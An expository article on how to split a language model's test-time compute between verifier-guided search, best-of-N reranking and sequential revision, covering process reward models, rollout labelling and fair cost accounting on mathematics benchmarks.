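# Dividing test-time compute between verifier-guided search and sequential revision

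## The three methods and the models they need

Test-time compute is the computation a language model uses on a problem after training. Writing a single answer uses the least. With more compute, the model can write many answers and submit one of them, build an answer step by step while a second model scores the steps, or revise its own earlier attempts. These methods all draw on the same generation budget, which researchers usually count in complete answers, so a budget of 16 allows 16 full answers to one problem.

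*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives this school algebra problem as an example: if f(x) = (3x − 2)/(x − 2), what is f(−2) + f(−1) + f(0)? The terms are 2, 5/3 and 1, so the answer is 14/3.

Best-of-N sampling uses the budget for 16 independent attempts and submits the one that a scoring model rates highest. Beam search scores partial answers. The language model writes 16 candidate first steps (16 tries at f(−2), say), the search keeps the four that the scoring model rates highest, and the language model continues each of them four ways, giving 16 candidates for the next step. In a revision chain, the model writes 16 answers in sequence, with earlier answers in view. On this problem, the first attempt by Snell and colleagues' revision model got f(−2) wrong, also made an addition error, and ended at 8/3. Its second attempt had all three terms right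 but added them up to 5. The third reached the correct answer, 14/3. With a budget of 16, the model would make thirteen more attempts, any of which might change the correct answer to a wrong one, so a chain also needs a way to choose among its answers.

The three methods use two components, a generator and a verifier. The generator is the language model that writes the answers; papers also call it the policy model, the base model or the proposer. The verifier is a model or program that scores answers, or parts of answers, without access to the correct one. Snell and colleagues treat the two as separate places to apply extra compute. Revision changes what the generator writes, because the earlier attempts in its prompt alter the probabilities of its next output. Reranking and search leave the generator as it is and change which of its outputs are kept.

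In 2024, Snell and colleagues had to fine-tune their model separately for checking and for revising, because even strong commercial models did both badly on mathematics. They expected later models to learn these skills in pretraining.

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a verifier to rerank 100 sampled answers to grade-school problems, and reported a gain roughly equal to that from a model 30 times larger. PRM800K, released in 2023, is a dataset of human verdicts on the individual steps of solutions. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, treat it as the representative case of human labelling. At the end of 2023, Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced human labels with step labels derived from sampled continuations. In *Recursive Introspection*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024)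 fine-tuned models to improve on their own previous attempts. Over five turns on grade-school problems, Llama 2 7B improved by 17.7%, while GPT-3.5, without that training, improved by 4.6%. A month later, Snell and colleagues compared search and revision using one generator (Google's PaLM 2-S*) and one benchmark (MATH, a set of high-school competition problems), and asked which method suits a given problem. They did not combine step-level search with a revision model.

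### Verifiers for answers and verifiers for steps

An outcome reward model, or ORM, scores a complete answer. Training one takes little more than a set of problems with known answers. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labeled each solution right or wrong based only on its final answer, and trained a separate model to predict the label. They note that some solutions reach the correct answer through bad reasoning and are still labeled right.

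A process reward model, or PRM, scores every step of a solution. It reads the problem and the solution so far and returns a number between 0 and 1. Most PRMs return the number directly, though Zheng and colleagues also describe generative ones, which write out a check of the step before scoring it. Beam search needs a model of this kind because it has to rank unfinished answers. PRMs are harder to train because an unfinished answer has no final number to compare with the answer key.

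Human annotators can label the steps for training a PRM, but paying them is expensive. Snell and colleagues first trained a PRM on the existing human labels in PRM800K, but even best-of-N sampling could easily exploit it. They suspected this was because GPT-4 had written the solutions in the dataset, while PaLM 2 wrote theirs. So they switched to the method of Wang and colleagues, which needs no annotators.

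It works like this. Take a sampled solution and cut it off after some step. Let a language model, the completer, finish the solution from there K times; each of these completions is a rollout. Then compare the K final answers with the known one. Wang and colleagues define two labels for the step:

hard label = 1 if at least one rollout ends correctly, otherwise 0

soft label = (rollouts that end correctly) / K

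Math-Shepherd used eight rollouts and trained on hard labels for convenience. Snell and colleagues sampled 16 solutions per question and ran 16 rollouts from each step with the same base model and prompt. They used soft labels, so a step from which 12 of the 16 rollouts end correctly is labelled 0.75. Training minimises the cross-entropy −(y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)), where y is the label and ŷ is the PRM's prediction. Over many examples, this loss is smallest when the prediction equals the true success rate.

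Labeling steps this way takes a lot of compute. A ten-step solution needs 160 rollouts, and a question with 16 such solutions needs 2,560. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) reports using about 23,040 A100 chip-hours to label nearly a million steps with eight rollouts each, or roughly ten chip-seconds per rollout. The labeling happens once, for training, and does not count against the generation budget of any later problem.

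### What a rollout label measures

Pass@1 is the probability that a single sampled answer is correct. A soft label estimates pass@1 from partway through a solution, that is, how often the completer reaches a correct answer given the problem and the steps so far. A hard label records only whether any of K tries succeeded.

Soft and hard labels can differ a lot. If the completer's true chance of success from some step is 10%, the soft label will average 0.1, but the hard label, with 16 rollouts, will be 1 with probability 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) analyzes the general case, treating the number of successes as a binomial draw, and finds that positive labels based on few successes are the least reliable. Soft labels are also noisy, but less so. At a true chance of 50%, 16 rollouts give an estimate with a standard error of 0.125.

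Neither label measures whether the step is valid. The first attempt at the algebra problem opened with f(−2) = 1, which is false. Suppose the completer habitually rechecks its work, and in 10 of 16 rollouts it corrects the error and reaches 14/3. The false step then gets a soft label of 0.63 and a hard label of 1. Conversely, a valid first step gets 0 if the completer cannot solve the problem. *SCAN* (2025) concludes that a PRM trained on such labels estimates the completer's potential to reach the answer from that point, and *Beyond the First Error* adds that false positives become more common when models reflect on their work and correct it.

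*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels, produced using seven models from the Qwen2.5 family, with human verdicts on PRM800K's test steps. The two agreed on 61% to 66.5% of steps. Agreement did not improve with model size. It was 63.1% for the 32-billion-parameter model and 66.5% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model tuned for mathematics. This can happen because a stronger completer fails less often after a good step but also reaches the right answer more often after a bad one.

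One fix, from Xie and colleagues, has another language model read each successful rollout and discard it if a later step corrected the step being tested. This raised agreement from 61% to 71% for one 7-billion-parameter model. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) also combines rollouts with a language model judge. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) keeps the rollouts but divides the success rate after a step by the success rate when starting from the problem alone, and sets the threshold for that ratio by comparison with human labels.

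The gap may not be a defect. Wang and colleagues deliberately defined a step's quality as "its potential to deduce the correct answer", and there is a good case that this definition suits search. Beam search has to select the partial answers that the generator is most likely to finish correctly, and a false step that the generator reliably repairs does little harm. This argument requires the completer to behave like the generator that will later continue from the step.

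For reranking, the evidence favours training PRMs on cleaner labels. Xie and colleagues had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write eight answers to each MATH problem and used different PRMs to choose among them. A PRM trained on raw hard labels picked a correct answer on 75.9% of problems, below the 78.0% that the generator scored with a single answer. The same base model, trained on the same 128,000 solutions with corrected labels, reached 82.1%, only 0.3 points above the 81.8% from a simple majority vote. However, the experiment used hard labels and rollouts from a different model than the generator, so it doesn't show how much cleaning would improve soft labels from the generator itself, which Snell and colleagues used.

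### Coverage, conversion and the best use of a budget

For a budget of 16 to pay off, at least one candidate has to be right, and the selection has to land on it. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, call the share of problems with at least one correct candidate coverage. The share of covered problems on which the correct candidate is the one submitted is conversion. (Their word is precision, which already means something else for classifiers.) A submitted answer can only be right if the problem was covered in the first place, so

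accuracy = coverage × conversion

Suppose a model generates 16 answers to each of 100 problems. At least one answer is correct for 80 of the problems, and the verifier picks a correct answer for 60 of those. Coverage is then 0.80, conversion 0.75 and accuracy 0.60. If doubling the budget raises coverage to 0.88 but lowers conversion to 0.66, because the verifier has twice as many wrong answers it could pick, accuracy falls to 0.58.

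Brown and colleagues observed something close to this when they sampled up to 10,000 answers per MATH problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the accuracy of the selection method that improved most rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. By the identity above, conversion fell from about 49% to 42%. The experiment used only 128 problems and a general-purpose reward model instead of a PRM trained for mathematics, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Lucky guessing probably does not explain the high coverage. When the researchers read 105 solutions with correct final answers from an easier benchmark, over 90% had sound reasoning.

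The identity also shows why one method does not suit every problem. In this literature, a problem's difficulty means how rarely a given generator solves it in one attempt, so it varies between models. If pass@1 on a problem is p, then N independent answers include a correct one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 16 answers, that is practically certain at p = 0.5, about 81% at p = 0.1, and about 15% at p = 0.01. At p = 0.5, nearly all of the remaining error lies in conversion, and more candidates barely help. At p = 0.01, the correct answer is usually missing, so even a perfect verifier could not select it. Search and revision are both meant to improve on the probability this formula gives, search by abandoning bad starts early and revision by making later attempts better than the first. Both can also do worse, because search can discard the only partial answer that would have succeeded,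 and a revision chain can keep repeating the same mistake.

Snell and colleagues write the choice as an optimisation. Let q be the problem, N the budget and y*(q) the correct answer. Let θ stand for the method and all its settings: 16 independent answers, or one chain of 16, or four chains of four, or beam search with four survivors per step. Running θ on q with budget N produces a submitted answer y, which varies from run to run. The compute-optimal policy is

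θ*(q, N) = argmax over θ of P(y = y*(q) | θ, N, q)

In words, for this problem and this budget, use whichever settings are most likely to end in a correct answer.

Nobody can apply the rule in that form because evaluating it requires the correct answer. Snell and colleagues instead sort problems into five groups by difficulty, find the settings that work best for each group on one set of problems, and apply them to other problems in the same group. In the best cases, this matched or beat best-of-N with a quarter of the compute. The approximation chooses settings by difficulty alone, so two problems that the generator solves at the same low rate get the same settings, even if one needs a new approach and the other only needs an addition error fixed.

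## Counting the cost of each method on one budget

Snell and colleagues measured compute in sampled answers when they matched best-of-N with a quarter of the compute. For search, that meant 16 answers instead of 64. But two methods that each sample 16 answers can differ severalfold in arithmetic, because one calls the verifier more often, and sixteenfold in waiting time, because one writes its answers in sequence while the other writes them in parallel. These differences can reverse a comparison. If one method leads by two points at 16 answers each but uses three times as much compute per answer, a fair comparison gives the other method 48 answers, and the other method may well win.

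This section uses an example problem with a budget of 16 answers. Each answer has ten steps of 50 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), for a total of 500 tokens per answer. The token counts exclude the text of the problem.

### Answers and tokens

Best-of-16 generates 16 answers of 500 tokens each, or 8,000 tokens in total, and the verifier scores each answer once. Beam search generates 16 candidates for each of ten 50-token steps, which also comes to 8,000 tokens, but the verifier has to score 160 partial answers instead of 16 complete ones.

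Lookahead search is a variant of beam search. Before the verifier scores a candidate step, the generator writes up to k further steps, and the score at the end of that continuation decides whether the candidate survives. Snell and colleagues charge for the extra writing:

cost of lookahead search = N × (k + 1) answers

With k = 1, the example generates the equivalent of about 32 answers, or 16,000 tokens. The exact figure is 15,200 tokens, because no step follows the tenth. To stay within a budget of 16 answers, the search could sample only eight candidates per step with k = 1, and only four with k = 3.

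A chain of 16 revisions also generates 8,000 tokens, but the model has to read its earlier attempts as well. Snell and colleagues trained their revision model with at most four earlier answers in context, and in longer chains they kept only the latest four. The model therefore rereads one answer on its second attempt, two on its third, three on its fourth, and four on every attempt after that. Over the whole chain it rereads 54 answers, or 27,000 tokens, which a count of generated tokens leaves out.

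| Method | Tokens generated | Verifier scores | Tokens the verifier reads (no caching / caching) | Earlier answers the generator rereads, in tokens | Tokens written one after another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 8,000 | 16 | 8,000 / 8,000 | 0 | 500 |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 8,000 | 160 | 44,000 / 8,000 | 0 | 500 |
| The same with one step of lookahead | 16,000 | 160 | 51,200 / 15,200 | 0 | about 1,000 |
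| Chain of 16 revisions | 8,000 | 16 | 8,000 / 8,000 | 27,000 | 8,000 |

### Floating-point operations

Floating-point operations (FLOPs) are the individual additions and multiplications that the hardware performs. They put reading and writing on one scale, because a model with P parameters needs roughly 2P of them per token in either case. (The approximation leaves out attention, whose cost grows with the length of the text.)

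In beam search, the verifier processes 50 tokens to score the first step and 500 to score the tenth. With 16 candidates and ten steps, this adds up to 44,000 tokens. Caching the intermediate results for text the verifier has already processed leaves only the 50 new tokens per score, which reduces the total to 8,000.

Suppose the verifier is as large as the generator. Best-of-16 processes 16,000 tokens, half written by the generator and half read by the verifier. Beam search processes 16,000 with caching and 52,000 without it, so it should be compared with best-of-16 if it uses caching and best-of-52 if it doesn't. A smaller verifier narrows the gap. With a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier and a 7-billion-parameter generator, uncached beam search uses about 1.8 times as much compute as best-of-16, instead of 3.25 times.

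Caching saves less computation in the revision chain. Models can normally reuse stored results only while the beginning of the text stays the same, and the beginning changes when the chain drops its oldest answer. From the sixth attempt on, the model has to reprocess all four earlier answers, so 22,000 of the 27,000 tokens still need processing. Including the final scoring, the chain processes 38,000 tokens, more than twice as many as best-of-16.

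Even studies that include the verifier in their FLOPs can undercount it. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) counts the generator and verifier separately, but it counts each PRM call as 2 × the verifier's parameters, which is the compute needed to read a single token. On that basis, beam search and best-of-N with 64 answers differ by only half a percent. In the worked example, a call involves at least 50 new tokens, so this count would be at least 50 times too low. The paper's timing measurements show that verification takes a notable share of the total latency.

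A small scoring verifier takes little compute to rerank complete answers. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, used a 32-billion-parameter model to sample answers to problems from AIME 2025, a high-school competition harder than most of MATH. Generating 32 answers to one problem took 2.0 × 10^16 FLOPs on average. Scoring them with a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier took 4.1 × 10^14, or 2% of that. The verifier was about a twentieth of the generator's size, and it read only the final write-up because the researchers had removed the long reasoning before it. A 32-billion-parameter verifier that writes a critique before giving its verdict needed 3.1 × 10^16 FLOPs to check all 32 answers once, over 50% more than generating them.

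### Waiting time and money

A model writes the tokens of one answer in order, but it can write 16 answers in parallel. If the hardware can run all 16 at once, best-of-16 takes as long as writing 500 tokens. The revision chain takes 16 times as long, and in that time the same hardware could finish best-of-256. Beam search takes the time to write 500 tokens plus ten pauses for scoring, and at each pause the faster candidates wait for the slowest.

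FLOPs are a poor guide to latency. A model has to fetch its parameters from memory each time it writes a token, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. When the model writes sixteen answers in parallel, each fetch serves sixteen tokens, instead of the one it serves in a single chain. *Kinetics* (2025) criticises earlier work on test-time compute, including that of Snell and colleagues, for largely overlooking memory access, and proposes a cost model that includes it.

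Montgomery and colleagues therefore also timed their methods on a single H100 GPU. They compared writing two critiques per answer with using the small scoring verifier, whose scores they combined with a majority vote. The small verifier gave higher accuracy at the same time budget for all budgets below 22.5 minutes per problem. A modest change in the budget greatly changed its lead, from 15.3 points at 13.8 minutes to 2.8 points at 15.7 minutes.

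Adding GPUs does little to speed up a sequential method. Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?*, spread a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model over four GPUs and got answers only 1.7 times faster on average. Because all four GPUs were occupied, each token used about 2.4 times as much GPU time. A 1.5-billion-parameter model ran slower on several GPUs than on one. Speculative decoding, in which a simple predictor guesses the next few tokens and the model checks them together, worked better. The study is preliminary and uses one benchmark. Its suspected explanation is that GPUs wait for one another when there is little parallel work, which would apply to any long chain.

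Providers usually charge several times more for a token that the model writes than for one that it reads. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at $0.30 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written. If this model serves as both generator and verifier, with no discount for cached text, best-of-16 costs 1.2 cents and the revision chain costs 2.0 cents. Beam search costs 3.4 cents if every continuation is a separate request, because the user also pays to send each partial answer back to the generator. At these prices, beam search costs 1.7 times as much as the chain, even though the chain needed more than twice the FLOPs of beam search on private hardware with caching.

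Those are DeepSeek's peak rates, and off-peak prices are about half. In Yang and colleagues' mathematics tests, that discount made sampling several Flash answers cheaper than one answer from the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, though still less accurate.

### What the main studies leave out

Snell and colleagues count sampled answers to compare methods, and use 2 × parameters × generated tokens to compare extra test-time compute with a larger model. Neither measure includes the verifier's calls or the text that the revision model rereads. They also leave out the sampling they use to estimate a problem's difficulty, and acknowledge that they do so for simplicity.

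Leaving out verifier calls favours beam search, which makes ten times as many of them as best-of-N in the worked example. The effect is small if the verifier is small and caches its work, and large otherwise. Leaving out rereading favours the revision chain over parallel sampling. The published fourfold saving is therefore a saving in the number of answers generated, and its size in FLOPs would depend on implementation details.

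Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, instead match methods by "sample size", the number of finished solutions. In their main comparison, beam search generates eight candidates at each step for every path it keeps. With a sample size of 16 in the worked example, beam search would generate 128 candidates per step and use 64,000 tokens, while repeated sampling would use 8,000. In Snell and colleagues' count, a beam search with a budget of 16 has 16 candidates per step, an eighth as many.

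The mismatch favours search, so the lead that Yu and colleagues report for search at small sample sizes is hard to interpret. At a sample size of 1, search chooses from eight candidates at every step, while repeated sampling produces only one answer. Their main conclusion, that search falls behind repeated sampling at larger sizes, is safer because search lost there despite generating far more text.

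### Charging for verification

Written critiques are the most expensive kind of verification, and the case where charging for it changes the result most. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, asked whether a fixed budget is better spent on more solutions or on checking fewer solutions more carefully. One option was to sample solutions and take a majority vote. The other was to have the same model write several critiques of each solution, average their verdicts and submit the solution with the highest average. With S solutions and V critiques of each, they measure cost as

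C(S, V) = S × (1 + λV)

where λ is the length of a critique divided by the length of a solution. Voting has V = 0 and costs S. If critiques are twice as long as solutions (λ = 2), a budget of 16 pays for 16 votes, or for five solutions with one critique each.

Singhi and colleagues' main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 128 MATH problems, with up to 256 solutions per problem and 32 critiques per solution. They had fine-tuned the model on examples from GPT-4o to write critiques. With 32 critiques per solution, checking matched voting with a quarter as many solutions. But at λ = 2, a solution with 32 critiques takes the same compute as 65 solutions without critiques. When the critiques were included in the compute budget, checking needed 8 times as much compute as voting to match it, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%.

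The same pattern held for other models, with different ratios. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which had no special training for critiques, needed 4 times the compute to match voting on MATH and 64 times to gain 1.7%. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, needed 4 times the compute to match voting on AIME 2025 and 16 times to gain 2.5%. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model nearly doubled voting's accuracy but used 256 times the compute.

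Checking beats voting at large budgets partly because voting stops improving, which happened at around 128 solutions in the main experiment. Checking can also select a correct answer that only a minority of solutions reached. This is probably why it helped most on hard problems, where its relative gain over voting reached 30%. Better critiques reduce the compute that checking needs. The fine-tuned verifier matched one that was only prompted, with up to 16 times less compute.

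For users who do spend compute on critiques, Singhi and colleagues estimated how to divide a growing budget between solutions and critiques. On MATH with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57, where C is the compute budget, and the best number of critiques per solution grew as C^0.39. With ten times the budget, the best split has about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many critiques of each. The number of solutions also grew faster for the two other models they fitted, with exponents of 0.75 for solutions and 0.32 for critiques in one, and 0.69 and 0.43 in the other.

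Their accounting also has gaps. They set λ from the maximum lengths they allowed (2,048 tokens for a critique and 1,024 for a solution), not from the lengths the model wrote, so the ratios of 8 and 128 are approximate. They count only tokens written, which leaves out the compute used to read each solution. They leave waiting time and beam search to future work. The results are also weak evidence about verifiers that only output a score, since Montgomery and colleagues got useful scores with 2% of the compute used for generation.

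Few studies count selection against the budget. Yang and colleagues list eleven earlier controlled studies of test-time compute, seven of which use a model to judge or score candidates. Only two of the seven count those calls against the budget. Singhi and colleagues count them in FLOPs, and Wang and colleagues count them in tokens and dollars. Snell and colleagues' study is among the other nine. Two of the eleven report costs in dollars, and none uses waiting time as its budget. These proportions are only a rough guide to the field, because Yang and colleagues drew up the list to show what their own benchmark adds, and it omits Montgomery and colleagues, who do count verification.

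### What a fair comparison reports

- The tokens that each model writes and reads, the size of each model, and whether the implementation caches text it has already processed.
- The number of verifier calls, and whether the verifier outputs a score or writes a critique.
- The waiting time, with the hardware and the number of answers it writes at once.
- The price in money, with separate rates for reading and writing.
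- Any sampling done beforehand to choose the method, such as an estimate of difficulty.
- The compute actually used as well as the limit, since a method may stop early. Under the same limit of four times a single answer's tokens, Yang and colleagues' revision method cost DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 9.6 cents per mathematics problem and their parallel method 17.6 cents.

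## Reranking complete answers and searching step by step

Best-of-N and beam search can use the same generator and the same verifier. Best-of-N uses the verifier's scores only to choose which finished answer to submit, while beam search also uses them after every step to choose which partial answers the generator continues.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N with a process reward model (PRM) takes four steps:

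1. Sample N complete answers independently from the generator, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. Score every step of every answer with the PRM.
3. Reduce each answer's step scores to one number.
4. Submit the answer with the highest number (plain best-of-N), or add up the numbers of all answers that reach the same result and submit the result with the highest total (weighted best-of-N).

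The two selection rules can disagree. Suppose the generator writes five answers to the algebra problem from the first section, whose correct answer is 14/3:

| Answer | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 14/3 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 8/3 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 14/3 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 8/3 | 0.25 |

Plain best-of-N submits 5, which has the highest single score. Weighted best-of-N submits 14/3, whose scores total 1.40, against 0.90 for 5 and 0.55 for 8/3. A majority vote, which ignores the scores, ties between 14/3 and 8/3.

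Weighted best-of-N protects against a verifier that occasionally gives a wrong answer a very high score, because one such answer rarely outweighs several that agree and have moderate scores. It does harm when the correct answer is rare, since a single correct answer that scores 0.95 loses to ten matching wrong answers that score 0.10 each. If the verifier gives every answer about the same score, the method becomes a majority vote.

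Snell, Lee and colleagues compared weighted and plain selection in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters* (2025), the conference version of their 2024 study. Weighted selection was more accurate with both a PRM and an outcome reward model (ORM). Plain selection came close with the PRM, but with the ORM it showed signs of verifier exploitation at large budgets.

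In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the OpenAI study that produced PRM800K, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found no noticeable gain from weighting. Their PRM was GPT-4 fine-tuned on human labels. A more reliable verifier leaves fewer mistakes for a vote to correct, which may explain the difference.

Weighting also requires a way to recognize equal answers that are written differently, such as 1/√3 and √3/3. In Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models* (2024), Edward Beeching, Lewis Tunstall and Sasha Rush report that comparing answers in pairs with algebra software sometimes took longer than generating them. They switched to converting each answer to a standard form once and counting how often each form appeared.

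Some tasks, such as programming, have no short result to compare, because two correct programs can differ in every line. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) applies PRM-guided search to writing software tests and submits the candidate with the highest score.

### From step scores to one answer score

Researchers have mostly used three rules for the third step of best-of-N: take the lowest step score, multiply all the step scores, or take the score of the last step. The choice can change which answer wins, as in this invented example:

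| Answer | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.3, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.9 |
| B (wrong) | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.5 |

The minimum and the product both select B, and the last score selects A.

A sensible rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores mean. Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM on human judgements of each step, so its scores estimate the chance that a step is correct. Multiplying them estimates the chance that every step is correct. The minimum is also reasonable, because one wrong step can ruin a solution. However, the product favours short answers. Ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60, while three steps at 0.90 each give 0.73.

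A PRM trained on soft rollout labels instead estimates how often the generator would reach the correct answer from the current step. Answer A might open with a valid but unusual approach that the generator seldom manages to finish. Its early scores would be low even though the steps are correct, and later scores would rise once the hard part is done. Answer B might open in the usual way and go wrong at the end. The minimum and the product of the scores penalise A for its difficult start. The last score avoids this and uses the most information, because it is based on the whole answer.

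Snell and colleagues compared the three rules and found that the last score worked best. They write that Lightman and colleagues and *Math-Shepherd* had preferred the minimum. *Math-Shepherd* did use the minimum, but Lightman and colleagues used the product. They reported that it did best of the four variants they tried, which combined the minimum or the product with two ways of treating steps labelled neutral. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) also uses the product, and its PRM likewise predicts whether each step contains an error.

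Snell and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their soft labels, which differ greatly from labels that are only 0 or 1, but they trained no hard-label PRM to check this. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind *Math-Shepherd*, had run a related test in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*. They trained verifiers on both kinds of rollout label and used them to rerank answers to grade-school problems, scoring each answer by its lowest step score (the minimum) or its highest (the maximum). The table gives the percentage of problems solved with verifiers built on three 7-billion-parameter models, two of which had extra training on MetaMath, a set of mathematics problems.

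| Labels and rule | Llemma | Llemma + MetaMath | Mistral + MetaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, maximum | 54.7 | 72.4 | 80.3 |
| Soft, minimum | 51.2 | 70.1 | 77.8 |
| Hard, maximum | 50.2 | 68.9 | 78.1 |
| Hard, minimum | 52.4 | 70.8 | 79.2 |

With soft labels, the maximum did better by 2.3 to 3.5 points, and with hard labels, the minimum did better by 1.1 to 2.2. Wang and colleagues explain that soft labels score good steps too low because the completer sometimes fails even after a good step, which misleads a rule based on the lowest scores. Hard labels score weak steps too high because one lucky rollout earns a 1, which misleads a rule based on the highest scores. The result supports Snell and colleagues' explanation, but it is not direct evidence for using the last score, which this comparison left out.

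In a separate analysis, Wang and colleagues combined the scores of only the last few steps. Accuracy rose as they added a few steps before the final one, but in most experiments it fell once they included early steps. On short Python programs written by PaLM 2-S, a verifier that combined the scores of all steps selected a correct program for 54.2% of the tasks, compared with 56.8% for an ORM. When it combined the scores of only the last three steps, it reached 57.8%. Snell and colleagues did not test combining only the last few scores.

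Hugging Face also found that the last step's score worked best with its PRM, so it is a sensible default for a verifier that predicts eventual success. Researchers are still trying other rules. The verifier in *PRISM* (2026) labels each step correct, neutral or incorrect, then judges the final answer separately. An answer judged wrong scores below 0.3 however good its steps look, while one judged correct scores at least 0.5, and more if its steps are clean. The step labels therefore mainly rank answers that have the same verdict.

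### PRMs and ORMs as rerankers

Like an ORM, a PRM that uses only its last score gives a finished answer a single score. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned one of each from PaLM 2-S* and found that the PRM still selected correct answers more often, and that its lead grew with the number of samples. They suggest that step-level training mainly works as representation learning, meaning that a model learning to judge every step also learns features that help it judge the whole answer.

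The amount of supervision could also explain the result. Sixteen ten-step solutions to a question give a PRM 160 labels, each based on 16 rollouts, but give an ORM only 16 labels. Wang and colleagues reduced this imbalance by generating additional solutions to train their ORM. The last score of their PRM still beat the ORM in all their experiments, but the margins were mostly small. Using the maximum rule, their PRM led the ORM by 4.16 percentage points on MATH, 0.67 on grade-school problems and 0.92 on the Python tasks.

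Lightman and colleagues found a larger difference using human labels. They had their verifiers choose among 100 answers to each of 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams. The PRM chose a correct answer for 72.9% of the questions, the ORM for 63.8% and a majority vote for 61.3%. Because the two verifiers had different training data, the team ran a second test with smaller models, in which they trained both kinds of verifier on the same solutions. The large PRM, rather than humans, supplied the labels. The verifiers trained on step labels did better at every dataset size. These results measure how well verifiers rerank finished answers, and a verifier that does this well may still judge unfinished answers poorly.

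### Beam search

Beam search needs answers that divide into steps. Snell and colleagues put four worked examples in the prompt, each with one step per line, and treated every new line as a new step. With a budget of N = 16 and M = 4 continuations of each surviving partial answer, the search goes as follows:

1. Sample 16 first steps from the generator.
2. Score each one with the PRM.
3. Keep the four with the highest scores and discard the other 12.
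4. Sample four different next steps for each of the four, which gives 16 partial answers again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the answers are complete, or for at most 40 rounds.
6. Apply weighted best-of-N to the 16 final candidates.

The search ranks a partial answer by its most recent score alone, because that score already estimates the chance of finishing correctly.

Suppose six of the 16 first steps in the algebra problem incorrectly compute f(−2) as 1, and the other ten correctly compute it as 2. Best-of-16 completes all 16 answers, including the six that begin with the wrong value. If the PRM ranks the incorrect steps low, beam search drops them after one line and uses the rest of the budget to continue from the correct value.

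After the second round, however, all four survivors may be continuations of the same first step. The 16 final candidates then share that step and any mistake in it. Agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among 16 independent answers, so the weighted vote at the end is less useful than in ordinary best-of-N.

Implementation errors are easy to miss. Hugging Face lost several days to problems with the template that formats prompts for Llama 3 models. By default, the template removed the line breaks at the end of each partial answer, so the model produced odd text in later steps. The software also inserted the start-of-text marker twice, which ruined accuracy even though the output still looked mostly coherent.

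### What "beam width" means

In most writing on language generation, "beam width" means the number of partial answers that survive each step. Snell and colleagues use it for M, the number of continuations generated from each survivor, and their search keeps the best N/M of N candidates. But the caption of their diagram describes a search that keeps the top M. Both descriptions give four survivors when N = 16 and M = 4. When N = 256 and M = 4, the algorithm in the text keeps 64 partial answers, while the one in the caption keeps four. Hugging Face follows the algorithm in the text.

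| Source | Candidates scored per round | Partial answers kept | Continuations of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues; Hugging Face | N | N/M | M, the "beam width" |
| Yu and colleagues | 8 × sample size | the "sample size" | 8 |

A search with a "beam width of 4" might therefore score either 16 or 256 candidates per round. The three numbers in the columns specify a search unambiguously, and the first determines most of the compute it uses.

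A larger M also makes selection more severe, because the search keeps only one in every M candidates. Snell and colleagues tested M = 4 and M = √N. At a budget of N = 256, the search keeps 64 partial answers and continues each four ways with M = 4, but keeps 16 and continues each 16 ways with M = √N. The two settings are identical at a budget of 16. At a budget of 4, the search with M = 4 keeps only one partial answer at a time.

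### Lookahead search and diverse verifier tree search

Lookahead search works like beam search, except that the generator continues from each candidate step for up to k more steps before that step is scored. Snell and colleagues had the generator write these continuations at temperature 0, always picking the most probable next token, to keep random variation out of the scores. With k = 0, lookahead search is ordinary beam search.

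Snell and colleagues argue that with an accurate PRM, looking ahead more steps (a larger k) should give better estimates of each step's value. They reason that scores become more reliable as an answer nears its end, and lookahead lets the search use a later score for an early decision. Wang and colleagues found that early step scores can hurt selection, which supports the premise that later scores are more reliable.

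The argument holds only if the PRM is accurate late in an answer and less accurate early on. If the early scores were exact, lookahead would make them worse. For example, if the generator succeeds 75% of the time from a given step, that step's exact score is 0.75. A single continuation carried through to the end is either right or wrong, so lookahead would move the score close to 1 or close to 0.

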